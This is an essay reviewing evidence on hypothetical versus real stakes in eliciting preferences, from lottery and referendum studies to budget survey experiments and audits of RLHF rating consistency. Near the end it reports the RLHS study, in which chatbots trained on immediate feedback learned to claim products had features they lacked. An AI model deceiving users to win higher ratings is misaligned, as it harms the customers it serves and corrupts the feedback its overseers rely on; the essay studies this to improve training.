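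Whitfill and Slocum's method doesn't need hypothetical and real amounts to be similar. They rescale each labeller's figures, which would remove the effect of a labeller doubling every figure. The results could still be wrong if a labeller doubled some figures and not others, and an overall ratio of hypothetical to real amounts can't rule that out.

### Tasks in which real stakes changed little

In some kinds of experiment, paying participants according to their choices makes hardly any difference. Brañas-Garza and colleagues (2023), in *Paid and hypothetical time preferences are the same*, asked 2,043 people in Spain, Nigeria and the United Kingdom to choose between smaller sums soon and larger sums later. Some received what they chose, some had a one-in-ten chance of receiving it, and some received nothing. The three groups were about equally patient, and the researchers could rule out differences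 larger than 0.18 standard deviations. Both options in this task are gains, so unpaid participants have no expense to overlook and little opportunity to make themselves look good.

The evidence on risk is less reassuring. In *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, Holt and Laury (2002) gave people a series of choices between safer and riskier lotteries. Multiplying hypothetical prizes by 20, 50 or 90 made little difference to people's choices, but when the larger prizes were paid in cash, people became sharply more cautious. Unpaid answers may therefore be an adequate guide when the stakes are a few dollars but fail when they are high, as they usually are in a hospital.

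The best evidence in favour of hypothetical choices comes from Switzerland, where some municipalities used to hold referendums on residents' citizenship applications. Voters received a leaflet describing each applicant. In *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) gave survey respondents similar descriptions of invented applicants. They compared how much each characteristic, such as country of origin, affected support in the survey and in the earlier referendums. The most accurate survey design showed two applicants side by side, and its estimates were within about two percentage points of the real effects on average.

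This result is more relevant to allocation than most of the shopping experiments, because the Swiss voters were deciding what happened to other people and gave up almost nothing themselves. The survey recovered the relative weight they gave to applicants' different characteristics. But citizenship wasn't scarce, so voters could accept one applicant without rejecting another. The match also shows only that the survey reproduced the voters' behaviour, including any prejudice in it.

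### Moral choices made for real

FeldmanHall and colleagues (2012), in *What we say and what we do*, gave people money that they could keep or give up to spare another person painful electric shocks. People who faced the real choice kept far more of the money than people who only imagined it. When the researchers described the imaginary situation in more detail, the answers moved closer to real behaviour. So some of the gap came from missing detail, which a hypothetical question can include without putting real money at stake.

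Participants in the experiment weighed their own money against someone else's pain, whereas an allocator divides a good among other people. Real temptation could make people less generous to strangers without changing which stranger they would help first. It also isn't obvious that the real choice is the better guide, since residents might want their hospital to follow the principle they endorse when they have nothing to gain by breaking it.

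Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, tested a choice that involved no personal payment. Participants watched a timer count down to an electric shock for five mice, and could press a button to shock one other mouse instead. The shocks were fake, but participants didn't know this. In this real version, 16% didn't press the button, compared with 34% of a separate group who said they wouldn't press it in a hypothetical version. Participants' answers to standard moral dilemmas also didn't predict whether they pressed the button.

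In the hypothetical version, 66% chose to shock the single mouse, and 84% did in the real one, so a planner who followed the majority would have made the same decision either way. But a system that tried to learn how strongly people favour saving the larger number would have learnt a different strength from each group. A system that tried to predict a particular person's choice could have been wrong even more often.

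### Overstated amounts and distorted priorities

Most of these experiments measure whether people overstate amounts, while an allocator with a fixed stock needs to know what comes first. The two problems can come apart. Suppose that option $i$ is really worth $v_i$ to someone, and that she states $s_i = k v_i$, with the same exaggeration $k$ for every option. For any package $S$ of options,

$$\sum_{i \in S} s_i = k \sum_{i \in S} v_i,$$

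so the best package by her stated values is also the best by her real ones. A clinic dividing 100 hours could ignore $k$. A council deciding how many hours to pay for in the first place could not, because it has to compare the stated values with actual money.

Some evidence suggests that hypothetical answers put goods in broadly the same order as real choices do. Murphy and colleagues cite a review that found a correlation of 0.89 between values from surveys and values inferred from market behaviour. In their own data, stated values explain most of the variation in real payments. But those stated values ranged from 8 cents to $301, and it isn't hard to tell a cheap good from an expensive one. Allocators usually have to choose between claims that are much closer in value.

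The evidence against a uniform $k$ is stronger. In two predictions from Murphy and colleagues' simplest model, the more valuable good is worth 3.7 times as much as the less valuable one by stated values ($26.55 against $7.18), but only 2.6 times as much by real payments ($10.24 against $3.89). Suppose that two services had these values and that the more valuable one took three times as many staff hours. Spending the hours on that service would be the better choice by stated values but the worse one by real payments, even though both measures rank it higher.

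Adding the same amount to the value of every option can also make the wrong choice look best. In the version of the clinic example where callbacks take 70 hours, suppose an Ashby resident values callbacks at 9, follow-up calls at 4 and interpreters at 3. She does best with callbacks alone, because the other two together are worth only 7 to her. If a wish to sound generous leads her to add 3 to each, her stated values become 12, 7 and 6. Their order is the same, but the other two now total 13, which is more than the 12 for callbacks.

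Penn's butterfly survey comes closer to a direct test. In Lexington, Kentucky, in 2016, he asked for donations to conserve either the monarch butterfly, which is famous and in decline, or the viceroy, which looks almost the same but is neither well known nor threatened. Some people faced real payments and others hypothetical ones. People overstated what they would give for both species, but by more for the monarch, which Penn attributes to its charisma. The larger overstatement need not change which species ranks higher, but a fund that divided its money in proportion to the stated amounts would give the monarch more than real donations would justify. People might also overstate their support for a children's ward more than for a continence clinic, though an experiment on butterflies can't establish that.

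## Survey experiments that add a cost to the question

Researchers randomly assign respondents to several groups and give each group a different version of the same policy question. One version leaves out the cost, and the others name something that people would have to give up. Because assignment is random, a large difference between the groups' answers must come from the added words. Respondents give up nothing in any group, and nobody carries out their answers, so these experiments isolate the effect of showing a trade-off from the effect of having to bear it.

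*Public Opinion and the Politics of Social Investment* (Busemeyer, 2017) reports a telephone survey of 8,905 people in eight western European countries in the spring of 2014. Interviewers asked one group whether the government should increase spending on education. They asked the other groups the same question but added "even if that implies" higher taxes, a higher public debt, or "cutting back spending in other areas such as pensions". Support was 71% with no cost stated, 48% with higher taxes, 41% with more debt and 26% with cuts elsewhere.

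Busemeyer and Garritzmann (2017), in *Public opinion on policy and budgetary trade-offs in European welfare states*, also report that support fell furthest when the increase would be funded by cutting other social benefits. The University of Konstanz's announcement of the research, *Education a top priority* (2017), gives slightly different percentages (73, 54, 42 and 27). The difference matters only for the tax-funded increase, which has majority support in the announcement (54%) but not in the paper (48%). Together, the two sources show only that about half of respondents supported it.

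A vaguer reminder of the cost may change answers much less. The International Social Survey Programme, which asks the same questions in many countries, warns respondents that more spending "might require a tax increase to pay for it". Busemeyer notes that more than 80% of respondents in Germany, Spain and several other countries still wanted more spending on education in 2006. Lindqvist, Persson and Sundell (2025) used surveys from the same programme and found that people generally want higher spending in most areas and lower taxes for most citizens. Countries whose policies then matched public opinion spent more without raising more revenue, and ran larger deficits. A government can borrow to cover such a gap, at least for a while, but a clinic with 100 staff hours can't allocate more than 100.

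### What happens to the order

When a resource is in fixed supply, a general fall in support matters less than a change in how people rank its uses. Bremer and Bürgisser surveyed 1,200 eligible voters in each of Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom in 2018 for *Public opinion on welfare state recalibration in times of austerity* (2022), asking about education, childcare and training for the unemployed. They used the same design in *Do citizens care about government debt?* (2022) to ask whether governments should reduce public debt, and added Spain. The table shows support for each policy, with the change in percentage points in brackets.

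| Policy | Study | Support with no cost stated | Support with a cost stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| More spending on education | Busemeyer | 71% | Higher taxes: 48% (−23); more debt: 41% (−30); cuts in areas such as pensions: 26% (−45) |
| More spending on education | Bremer and Bürgisser | 88% | Less training for the unemployed: 61% (−27); lower pensions: 55% (−33); less childcare: 44% (−44) |
| More childcare | Bremer and Bürgisser | 75% | Lower unemployment benefits: 46% (−29); lower child benefits: 40% (−35) |
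| More training for the unemployed | Bremer and Bürgisser | 73% | Less childcare: 38% (−35); lower pensions: 32% (−41) |
| Lower public debt | Bremer and Bürgisser | 73% | Lower government spending: 50% (−23); higher taxes: 33% (−40) |

Education stays ahead of training when both are funded from the same source. Its lead is 15 points when no cost is stated, 6 points when the money comes from childcare and 23 points when it comes from pensions. So in this case, answers to the cost-free question ranked the two correctly but did not show how large the lead would be once a cost was stated.

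Comparing support for policies that require different cuts is riskier. Education at the expense of childcare has 44% support, and childcare at the expense of unemployment benefits has 46%. A planner with only these figures might put childcare first, although the difference comes from what would be cut in each case.

The percentages also exaggerate how many people turned against a policy. Bremer and Bürgisser asked for answers from 0 to 10 and counted only 6 and above as support, so someone who moved from 7 to 5 no longer counted as a supporter, even though 5 is the neutral midpoint. Only half of the respondents supported lower debt when it meant lower spending, but the average answer was still slightly favourable, at 5.6.

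The order changes more when people have to compare whole packages. In the second part of their welfare study, Bremer and Bürgisser showed respondents pairs of reforms and asked them to choose one, five times over. Each reform raised, lowered or left alone six kinds of social spending. That allows $3^6 = 729$ combinations, but the researchers kept only those with as many increases as decreases. With $k$ of each, the number of combinations is

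$$\sum_{k=0}^{3} \frac{6!}{k!\,k!\,(6-2k)!} = 1 + 30 + 90 + 20 = 141.$$

In these packages, higher spending on pensions raised the chance that people chose a reform by almost 5 percentage points, and higher spending on education raised it by almost 4. Raising or lowering spending on childcare made no difference, although 75% of respondents had supported more of it when the question mentioned no trade-off. More training for the unemployed, which 73% had supported, lowered the chance by 2.5 points. Every increase in these packages came with a cut to something else, so respondents may still like training but, on average, seem to have preferred what it displaced.

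Lower debt lost its appeal in the same way. Nearly three-quarters of respondents agreed with it in isolation, but when Bremer and Bürgisser combined it with taxes and spending in policy packages, it had no effect on which package people chose. A planner who ranked policies by how many people agreed with each in isolation would have put debt reduction level with training and just behind childcare, without knowing that people would give up almost nothing for it.

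A vote on a principle for a chatbot is like the survey questions that mention no cost. The Americans who voted on "AI should be respectful" for Huang and colleagues' public constitution weren't told what a model might do less of as a result. A version with a tradeoff could add "even if it corrects users' mistakes less often". The policy surveys give a developer good reason to expect that adding a tradeoff would reduce support, and much more for some principles than for others. But she can't tell from the surveys which principles would lose the most support, since that depends on how much people value each principle and which tradeoff she names.

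### Budgets that add up

None of the statements in these surveys gives an amount. "Higher taxes" could mean £10 a year or £1,000, and a cut to pensions could involve far more money than a cut to child benefits. Bremer and Bürgisser left the amounts out because respondents in a pilot study had found more specific versions overwhelming. Each rise in a package comes with a fall, but the two may not be equal. The answers show which direction people would move the budget, but not how many hours of childcare they would exchange for an hour of teaching.

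In *Measuring Attitudes towards Public Spending using a Multivariate Tax Summary Experiment*, Barnes, Blumenau and Lauderdale (2021) wanted to learn how much public spending people want if more spending means higher tax. The British government sends taxpayers a statement showing how much of their tax goes to each area of spending, and the researchers used it to build alternative budgets. Each alternative changed spending in three areas and, two-thirds of the time, also changed the total tax bill. The spending changes always added up exactly to the change in tax. Respondents saw each change in pounds and as a percentage, calculated for someone on roughly the median income. They made five choices between the current budget and an alternative, and could also answer "not sure".

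On average, respondents wanted to spend 19% more on housing, 17% more on the environment, 15% more on health, 13% more on pensions and 11% more on education. They wanted to cut overseas aid by 55% and payments to the European Union, which Britain still belonged to, by 58%. Those two budgets are small, so the savings wouldn't cover the increases, and respondents were willing to pay more tax to make up the difference. This is some evidence against the common complaint that voters want more public spending without paying for it.

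No respondent stated any of those percentages. People only picked one budget over another, which is ordinal data, and the researchers used a model to work out the amounts. They assumed that person $i$ has a preferred sum $\psi_{ij}$ for each area $j$, and likes a budget less the further its sums $A_j$ are from the preferred ones:

$$u_i(A) = -\sum_j \beta_j (A_j - \psi_{ij})^2.$$

The weight $\beta_j$ measures how much a departure matters in that area, and the model gives everyone the same weights. It also assumes that the amount someone wants to spend on health doesn't depend on what goes to other areas. Five answers are too few to find one person's preferred budget, so the model estimates the spread of preferences across the population.

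The researchers then checked the result in a second survey, using a test they had published in advance. More people chose the estimated budget than the existing one, but by a smaller margin than the model had predicted. Barnes and colleagues call this a "moderate success". An allocator could reasonably use such a model to draw up a shortlist, but the second survey suggests asking people directly about the winning plan before adopting it.

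In another check, they used only the comparisons in which tax stayed the same. People then wanted to spend less, but their relative preferences among the areas remained similar. The option of raising more money therefore affected how much people wanted to spend overall more than it affected their priorities, which is encouraging for a planner whose stock is fixed.

### What a fall in support means

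The lower figure may be closer to people's real priorities, because they have weighed a benefit against a loss instead of just approving of the benefit. Hansen's *Individuals, Institutions, and Public Preferences over Public Finance* (1998) offers some support for this view. It found that Americans' answers to questions that set taxes, deficits and spending against each other were "remarkably well structured". If people reacted at random to an unpleasant word, their answers to different trade-offs should contradict each other more often.

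The word "tax" can't be the whole explanation either. Of the three costs in the education survey, higher taxes reduced support the least, and the version that reduced it the most proposed cuts in areas such as pensions and didn't mention tax. In the debt study, taxes reduced support more than spending cuts did. One plausible reason for the difference is that "lower government spending" could mean cuts to anything, including programmes the respondent dislikes, while most people can picture what a cut to pensions would mean.

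Support also depends on who would pay. When Bremer and Bürgisser tested different taxes separately, raising everyone's income tax made a package 6.8 points less likely to win, and raising VAT, the tax on purchases, made it 6.4 points less likely. But people supported higher taxes on top incomes to pay for more public spending. Respondents who hear only "higher taxes" have to guess whose taxes would rise, so two people may give opposite answers because they guessed differently.

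The form of a payment can change people's answers even when its value stays the same. Clarke and Fox (2015), in *Perceptions of Taxing and Spending*, compared support for government help given as a tax credit with support for the same help given as a cheque or cash. People strongly preferred the tax credit and also thought it cost less. When support falls after a cost is added, the form of the cost could therefore be part of the reason. To separate the effect of the form from that of the amount, a researcher could present the same sum to different groups as a tax, a fee or a cut to another service. If support were the same in every group, the fall would be due to the amount rather than the form.

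Labels have a similar effect. *Tax preferences, fiscal transparency and the meaning of welfare* (Stanley and Hartman, 2017) examines the tax statements that Barnes and colleagues later used, and argues that the category "welfare" can reduce support for public spending by making existing redistribution seem unfair. Anyone who shows residents the current budget to make trade-offs visible also has to choose what to call each spending category.

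Respondents may not believe the stated cost. As Barnes and colleagues point out, someone who thinks the government wastes money can consistently want more spending without a tax rise. Asked about education spending "even if that implies higher taxes", that person might disagree because they think the tax is unnecessary, or agree because they don't expect it to happen. Disbelief can therefore raise or lower measured support. Researchers could ask respondents afterwards whether they believed the cost, much as Penn asked people in Kentucky whether they had believed that their answers would count. The problem may be smaller for physical goods such as kidneys, because few people think a hospital could find another one by cutting waste.

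The studies disagree most about the trade-off they both tested. In Busemeyer's survey, 26% supported more education spending at the expense of "other areas such as pensions". In Bremer and Bürgisser's survey, 55% supported it at the expense of pensions. The surveys differed in year, countries and answer scale, and one was conducted by telephone and the other online. "Other areas such as pensions" may also suggest several cuts instead of one. Nobody has shown which of these differences explains the 29-point gap, so it would be unwise to treat either percentage as the share of Europeans who would accept the trade-off.

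### When people reject every trade

Busemeyer also reports an experiment that tested the same trade-off in both directions. Half of the sample heard a proposal for the government to cut pensions and unemployment benefits to spend more on education and families, and 11% agreed while 72% disagreed. The other half heard the reverse proposal, and 8% agreed while 75% disagreed.

These answers don't show which of the two kinds of spending people value more. People may think the present division is about right, so that moving money either way would lose more than it gained. They may also dislike any proposal that takes something away from somebody. Hansen's respondents, too, were "overwhelmingly partial" to existing policy.

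A preference for the status quo is useful to a government that can maintain it. But suppose two of the clinic's nurses resign and it loses 60 of its 100 hours. It asks residents whether to drop callbacks to protect interpreters, and whether to drop interpreters to protect callbacks. Most say no to both, but the remaining 40 hours can't cover both services. The clinic would do better to describe two complete timetables for those hours and ask residents to pick one. An AI system that allocates organs or emergency staff will often face this problem, because there may be no existing allocation to keep.

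Telling people who would lose from a policy also encourages them to answer in their own interest. In Busemeyer's survey, 63% of people with small children at home disagreed with shifting money towards education and families, compared with 75% of people without small children at home. In Bremer and Bürgisser's packages, a cut to pensions made retired people 10.5 points less likely than others to support a reform. Nobody's pension depended on the answer, so people can answer in their own interest even when their answers don't affect what they receive. A developer who adds costs to the questions therefore has to be more careful about whom she asks, since a panel with few retired people might give pensions too little weight.

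Stating a cost in the question doesn't remove hypothetical bias, so fewer people might agree to higher taxes if they actually had to pay them. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not correct this, even though every budget in it balances to the pound.

### Approving of a rule and living under it

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016), in *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles*, asked people about self-driving cars that might have to either kill several pedestrians or sacrifice their passenger. Across six online studies, participants approved of cars that would sacrifice the passenger to save more lives and wanted other people to buy them, but they preferred a car for themselves that would always protect its passengers. They also disapproved of a law requiring cars to sacrifice the passenger in such cases, and said they would be less willing to buy a car under such a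 law.

Nobody in these studies bought a car, although this result is sometimes cited as evidence that moral approval is easy to give and that buying reveals what people really value. Both answers were hypothetical and had no consequences for the participants, who knew throughout that either the passenger or the pedestrians would die. The questions differed in the role they gave participants: one asked them to judge how cars in general should behave, and the other asked them to imagine being a passenger in one. An education survey that adds "even if that implies higher taxes" may unintentionally change respondents' role in the same way, by reminding them that they are taxpayers as well as citizens.

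The two answers are useful for different decisions. A carmaker that wants to know whether its cars will sell should ask what people would buy. A hospital that wants a fair rule for allocating ventilators has a good reason to ask people what the rule should be before they know which patient they will be, because it can't follow the rule each person would choose for her own family for everybody at once.

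If people are free to stay away, the hospital also has to consider whether they would accept the rule for themselves. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that requiring cars to sacrifice their passengers to save more people could lead to more deaths overall by delaying the adoption of a safer technology. Patients waiting for a kidney usually can't go elsewhere, but some potential donors might decline to register if they disliked the rule an AI system used to choose recipients.

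## Audits of the ratings used to train language models

The policy surveys asked about subjects that most people have thought about before, such as taxes and schools. People who rate chatbot answers often have stranger tasks, such as scoring a greeting out of 100 or judging how harmful it would be for a chatbot to fulfil a request. If a rater wouldn't give the same score twice, there may be no preference for the rating to record, which is a more basic problem for the developer than the rating being cost-free.

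Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this is common in RLHF, and that AI researchers have worked hard on how to combine ratings but neglected what the ratings contain. They examined two public datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' answers. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100.

### What a rating can record

Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four types. Each example in the table comes from one PRISM participant who scored the same answer to the same prompt more than once. The last column shows how many of 44 inconsistent cases the researchers assigned to each type.

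| Type | What lies behind the rating | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No opinion; the rater answers because the task requires it | A friendly reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | An opinion put together on the spot from whatever seems relevant | A neutral reply about whether a celebrity is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | Confusion about the task, or inattention | A reply that only repeated the user's words: 47 and 1 | 4 |
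| Genuine preference | A real view, though perhaps an unsettled one | A reply agreeing with a political statement: 63 and 85 | 1 |

Developers need to handle each type differently. They should drop non-attitudes or give them less weight, ask better questions where people construct their preferences, and repair the task where it confuses people. Genuine preferences are worth keeping even when raters disagree. An allocator also needs to tell the types apart. If residents split evenly between two patients, they may think the two claims are equally strong, and drawing lots would respect that view. But they may also have no view, and then the hospital has learnt nothing from asking them.

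A rater who picks answer A over answer B 75% of the time may have a weak preference for A, or may pick it because it usually came first on the screen. Random utility models, which treat inconsistent choices as a sign that two options are close in value, don't distinguish these cases. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a developer can often treat the 75% rate as a weak preference and train on it. But if the rate is due to the order of the answers, a model trained on the rater's choices would learn from the layout.

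Consistency tests are meant to expose such problems. A researcher can show a rater the same item on different days, reword it without changing its meaning, swap the order of two answers, or compare the rater's scores on different items that depend on the same value. None of these tests catches people who understand a question differently from one another but apply their own understanding consistently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean comforting. Two residents asked which patient is "most deserving" could also pass every test even if one means the sickest patient and the other means the one who has waited longest.

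### How often the scores change

PRISM looked for people who had rated nearly identical prompts twice, and called two scores inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. Of the 683 pairs it found, 136 (20%) were inconsistent.

This figure probably overstates the problem, because a person who asks the same question twice may get two different answers. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs involved identical answers, and 44 of those came from the same chatbot model. In many of the others, the rater may have liked one answer better. An appendix gives a much higher rate, 55%, for a wider pool of about 44,000 pairs, but the same objection seems to apply, since the researchers matched pairs by the similarity of their prompts.

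In the 44 remaining cases, which are harder to explain away, the two scores differed by 35 points on average and by 90 in one case. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 57% of these cases as non-attitudes. That figure doesn't apply to ratings in general, because they had already set aside every consistent rating.

Ghafouri and colleagues classified the cases by judgment, asking among other things what kind of content the rater had seen and whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it. All 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, ended up as non-attitudes. Their method made this pattern very likely, since they used the type of content to choose the category, yet they take it as support for their categories. A rater who clicked without reading, or who scored each answer against whatever she had just seen, could also have given a greeting 10, 50 and 100. The researchers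 acknowledge that their labels are interpretations, because nobody can observe what a rater was thinking.

Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same request twice, so the effect of wording was tested on seven pairs of similar requests, three of which were judged equivalent. In one equivalent pair, both versions asked how to push a nuclear reactor beyond its limits while defeating its safety systems. The average harm scores were 80 for one version and 65 for the other, and one person gave them 100 and 0. Across the three equivalent pairs, 71% of people's scores changed by no more than 15 points between versions, while 17% changed by more than 30.

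In the other four pairs, one request was meant to be clearly worse, for example because it asked for a more graphic account of children abusing a cat. About 8% of the time, a rater scored the milder request as more harmful by over 15 points.

So most raters were consistent when the wording changed, but roughly one in six were not. I'd treat that as a rough estimate, since it rests on three pairs of requests and a single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent. Ghafouri and colleagues also ran their own survey, in which two of the 15 participants (about 13%) were inconsistent.

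### Removing the inconsistent raters

Their most striking claim is that inconsistent raters push the results in one direction. To measure inconsistency across a whole dataset, they grouped the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as privacy and self-harm, and used every case in which a rater had scored at least five requests on one theme. For rater $a$ and theme $t$, the measure is

$$\text{Inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}_{a,t}}{\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}_a^{\text{rand}}(t)\big]}.$$

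The ratio divides the variance of a rater's scores within a theme, which measures how widely they spread, by the average variance of equally large sets of scores drawn at random from everything that person rated. If a rater's privacy scores have a variance of 400 and her random sets average 800, her ratio is 0.5. A ratio near 1 means that her scores within a theme vary about as much as scores picked at random.

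Most raters averaged below 1. There was no separate cluster of bad raters, and age, politics, education and personality predicted almost none of the differences between raters, so a developer couldn't screen out inconsistent ones in advance.

The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.19 points higher, on average, than the less consistent half. The paper's abstract wrongly describes this gap as the shift from filtering out inconsistent raters. If the halves are equal in size and rated the same requests, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points.

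The abstract also reports that filtering flipped the majority harm label for 18.6% of requests. To obtain labels, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and called a request harmful if most of them scored it above 50. The appendix gives no percentage, only the number of requests whose label changed compared with draws from all raters: 17 when the researchers drew only from the more consistent half, and 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. If the 18.6% combines both counts, the dataset has about 150 requests, and removing the inconsistent raters changed about 11% of the labels. Splitting the raters at random would also flip some close calls, but the researchers don't report how many.

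A deeper problem with the ratio is that requests on the same theme can vary widely in how harmful they are. Suppose five privacy requests range from looking up a public record to tracking a former partner. A rater who scores them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 95 has a larger variance than one who gives all five 90, although the first rater may have read them more carefully. Removing "inconsistent" raters could therefore remove some of those who distinguish between more and less harmful requests. The same problem could explain part of the 13-point gap, because someone who scores everything on a harmful theme near the top has both a low variance and a high average.

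Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether filtering or reweighting raters in this way produces a better reward model. A hospital that filtered residents' answers before training an allocation system would face the same uncertainty and would also have to justify ignoring people whose answers varied.

Repeating a few questions is an easier first step. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that 500 repeated items would add $250 to a $5,000 rating task. For an allocation system, raters could see some pairs of patients twice, with the order reversed the second time. This seems worthwhile because allocation studies have also found that people give unstable answers when choosing between kidney patients.

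### Whether missing costs are to blame

Ghafouri and colleagues did not compare raters who had something at stake with raters who had nothing at stake. Their results therefore can't show whether people contradict themselves because they have nothing at stake, or how much of the inconsistency would remain if their answers had consequences for them.

Stakes would probably help with some types of rating more than others. A rater who could lose money by being careless has a reason to notice that a chatbot has only repeated the question. But a cost seems unlikely to give anyone a real opinion about a reply to "Hello". A person constructing a preference might think for longer if the choice mattered, but could still be swayed by the wording. Ghafouri and colleagues report that the inconsistencies also appeared among raters who had passed attention checks, which suggests that laziness isn't the whole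 explanation.

### Where ordinary ratings work

Many ratings don't have these problems. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably hold stable preferences when one answer is clearly better than another, and that comparing two concrete answers can be easier than answering an abstract question about values. Most people will reliably prefer a correct recipe to a garbled one whether or not they have to cook it.

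*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* used a reward model to predict people's choices in six preference datasets. On the tenth of pairs where the model was most certain, it matched the human choice more than 90% of the time in most of the datasets. It matched less often when pairs it was less certain about were included. Raters choosing at random would not produce such agreement.

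Some of the agreement between raters may come from their instructions. *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* (D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth, 2026) studies OpenAI's public documents from 2017 onwards and compares RLHF with survey research. It argues that developers tell raters in advance how to interpret "good" behaviour, then filter out or collapse the disagreements that remain. This is a sensible way to get consistent quality, but it makes the ratings weak evidence of what the public would want.

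Some allocation decisions are clear. Nearly everyone would send an ambulance to a heart attack before a sprained ankle, and unpaid raters could teach a system to do the same. Close cases are harder, and their ratings are the least stable. Even a stable rating can be wrong if the rater doesn't know what will happen next.

### Rating before and after the outcome

A shopper asks a chatbot for a television with 8K resolution, gets a confident recommendation, and rates the service highly. When the television arrives, it isn't 8K. Her rating was sincere, but it depended on a prediction the chatbot had influenced. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that training on such ratings can teach a chatbot to mislead people. The paper's remedy is reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which the evaluator sees a simulated outcome before giving feedback.

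In their main experiment, a chatbot helped customers choose among three products. It could see each product's price and features, while the customer could not see the features and had to ask. The customer had one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution. Liang and colleagues measured how well she did by her utility $U$:

$$U = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if she buys nothing,} \\ -1 & \text{if the product fails her requirement,} \\ \dfrac{\text{lowest price of a suitable product}}{\text{price she paid}} & \text{if the product meets it.} \end{cases}$$

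If the suitable televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one gives a utility of 1 and buying the dearer one gives 0.77.

A language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, and no human took part in the training. The model talked to two shops' chatbots, decided what to buy from each, and rated one shop's service above the other's. Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 such comparisons for each task and used them to train smaller models as shopping assistants. Under immediate feedback, the simulated customer compared the shops without being told how the purchases turned out. Under what they call partial hindsight, it was first told whether each purchase met the requirement.

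As training on immediate feedback continued, satisfaction rose and utility fell. For one model, Llama-2-7B, final satisfaction averaged 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while utility averaged −0.71. Since only a failed purchase scores below zero, at least 71% of the simulated customers must have bought something that didn't meet their requirement. The chatbot had learned to claim that products had features they lacked.

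Training with partial hindsight reduced average satisfaction to 0.41 but raised utility to 0.18. The remedy works because the simulated outcome depends on what the customer bought, not on how the chatbot described it, so a false description doesn't improve the rating once the outcome is known. The simulation didn't have to be very accurate. Utility still reached 0.12 when the small shopping assistant simulated the outcomes itself. Liang and colleagues found the same conflict between satisfaction and utility in tests with restaurant recommendations and course advice.

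In a later test of two finished chatbots, 200 people each talked to one, chose whether to buy, and rated the service out of 5 before and after learning the outcome.

| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (whether buyers returned the product) | 64% | 23% |

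Before the outcome, people rated the two chatbots almost equally, so a developer relying on those ratings would have had no reason to choose the more honest one. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), participants making financial and emotional decisions also gave manipulative and other AI agents similar ratings for soundness and informativeness.

Liang and colleagues found some evidence, though not conclusive, that human feedback would have had the same effect in training as their simulated customer. In ten scenarios with 30 participants each, the simulated customer preferred the same shop as the majority every time. But if the true rate of agreement were only 74%, ten matches out of ten would still happen about one time in twenty. Comparing the simulated customer only with the majority also leaves out the people who disagreed, and an allocator can't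 assume that they don't matter.

Participants had nothing to lose in either condition, since everyone received $1.10 whatever they bought and the purchases were imaginary. Their ratings became a better guide because they knew more about the consequences, even though they didn't have to bear them. A panel's judgments of an allocation system could improve in the same way if its members first saw how patients fared, even if they had nothing at stake themselves.

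But the panel would have to see the right outcomes. Liang and colleagues describe a simulated customer who needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The partial-hindsight chatbot told her that only the $950 model had them, although a $770 model did too. She bought the more expensive one and it met her requirement, so she couldn't tell from the outcome that a cheaper one would have done so too. Similarly, if evaluators of a system that allocates hospital beds see only how well the treated patient recovered, they can rate the system highly even when it overlooked someone who would have benefited more.

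Shopping also has a clear test of success, because the television either has the required resolution or it doesn't. Simulating what happens to two patients would give people better information, but they would still have to judge how much a year of life for one should count against relief from pain for the other.

### The missing experiment on stakes

A short search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that randomly assigned raters of AI answers to different stakes and compared their preferences. Such a study may exist, but the closest ones the search found varied something other than the stakes.

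*Golden Questions* comes closest, since its annotators could earn a bonus by passing hidden checks. The experiment tested realistic comparisons with a clear answer against instructions such as "select the first option", and the realistic checks better separated accurate annotators from inaccurate ones. The paper's theory also suggests a limit to how much effort a bonus can encourage. As the number of checks grows, a worker who performs slightly above the pass mark becomes almost certain to be paid, so she can save effort by performing closer to that mark. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a guide to paying participants in studies of decisions made with AI, notes that bonuses can make a task feel more serious but similarly warns that larger ones may not produce better work.

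*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes experiments that randomly assigned people to different questions, training or information, but did not vary what they stood to gain or lose.

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, compare ratings of advice with a real decision. They entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize each would give to a malaria charity, promising to carry out the winner's decision. Some participants first discussed it with ChatGPT, some with another person, and some with nobody. Participants rated ChatGPT's advice as more convincing and of higher quality than a person's by about 0.9 standard deviations, a large difference. Yet average donations did not differ significantly between the groups, at £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking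 to a person and £30.40 with no advice.

The ratings could still be right. When ChatGPT and the human advisers suggested an amount, it was nearly the same, about £36, so there was little reason for donations to differ. People may also value a well-explained answer that leaves their decision unchanged. But a developer who saw only the ratings might have expected ChatGPT to change how people divided the money, and there was no sign that it did. Every decision-maker faced the same lottery, so the experiment didn't test whether higher stakes would have changed the ratings or the donations.

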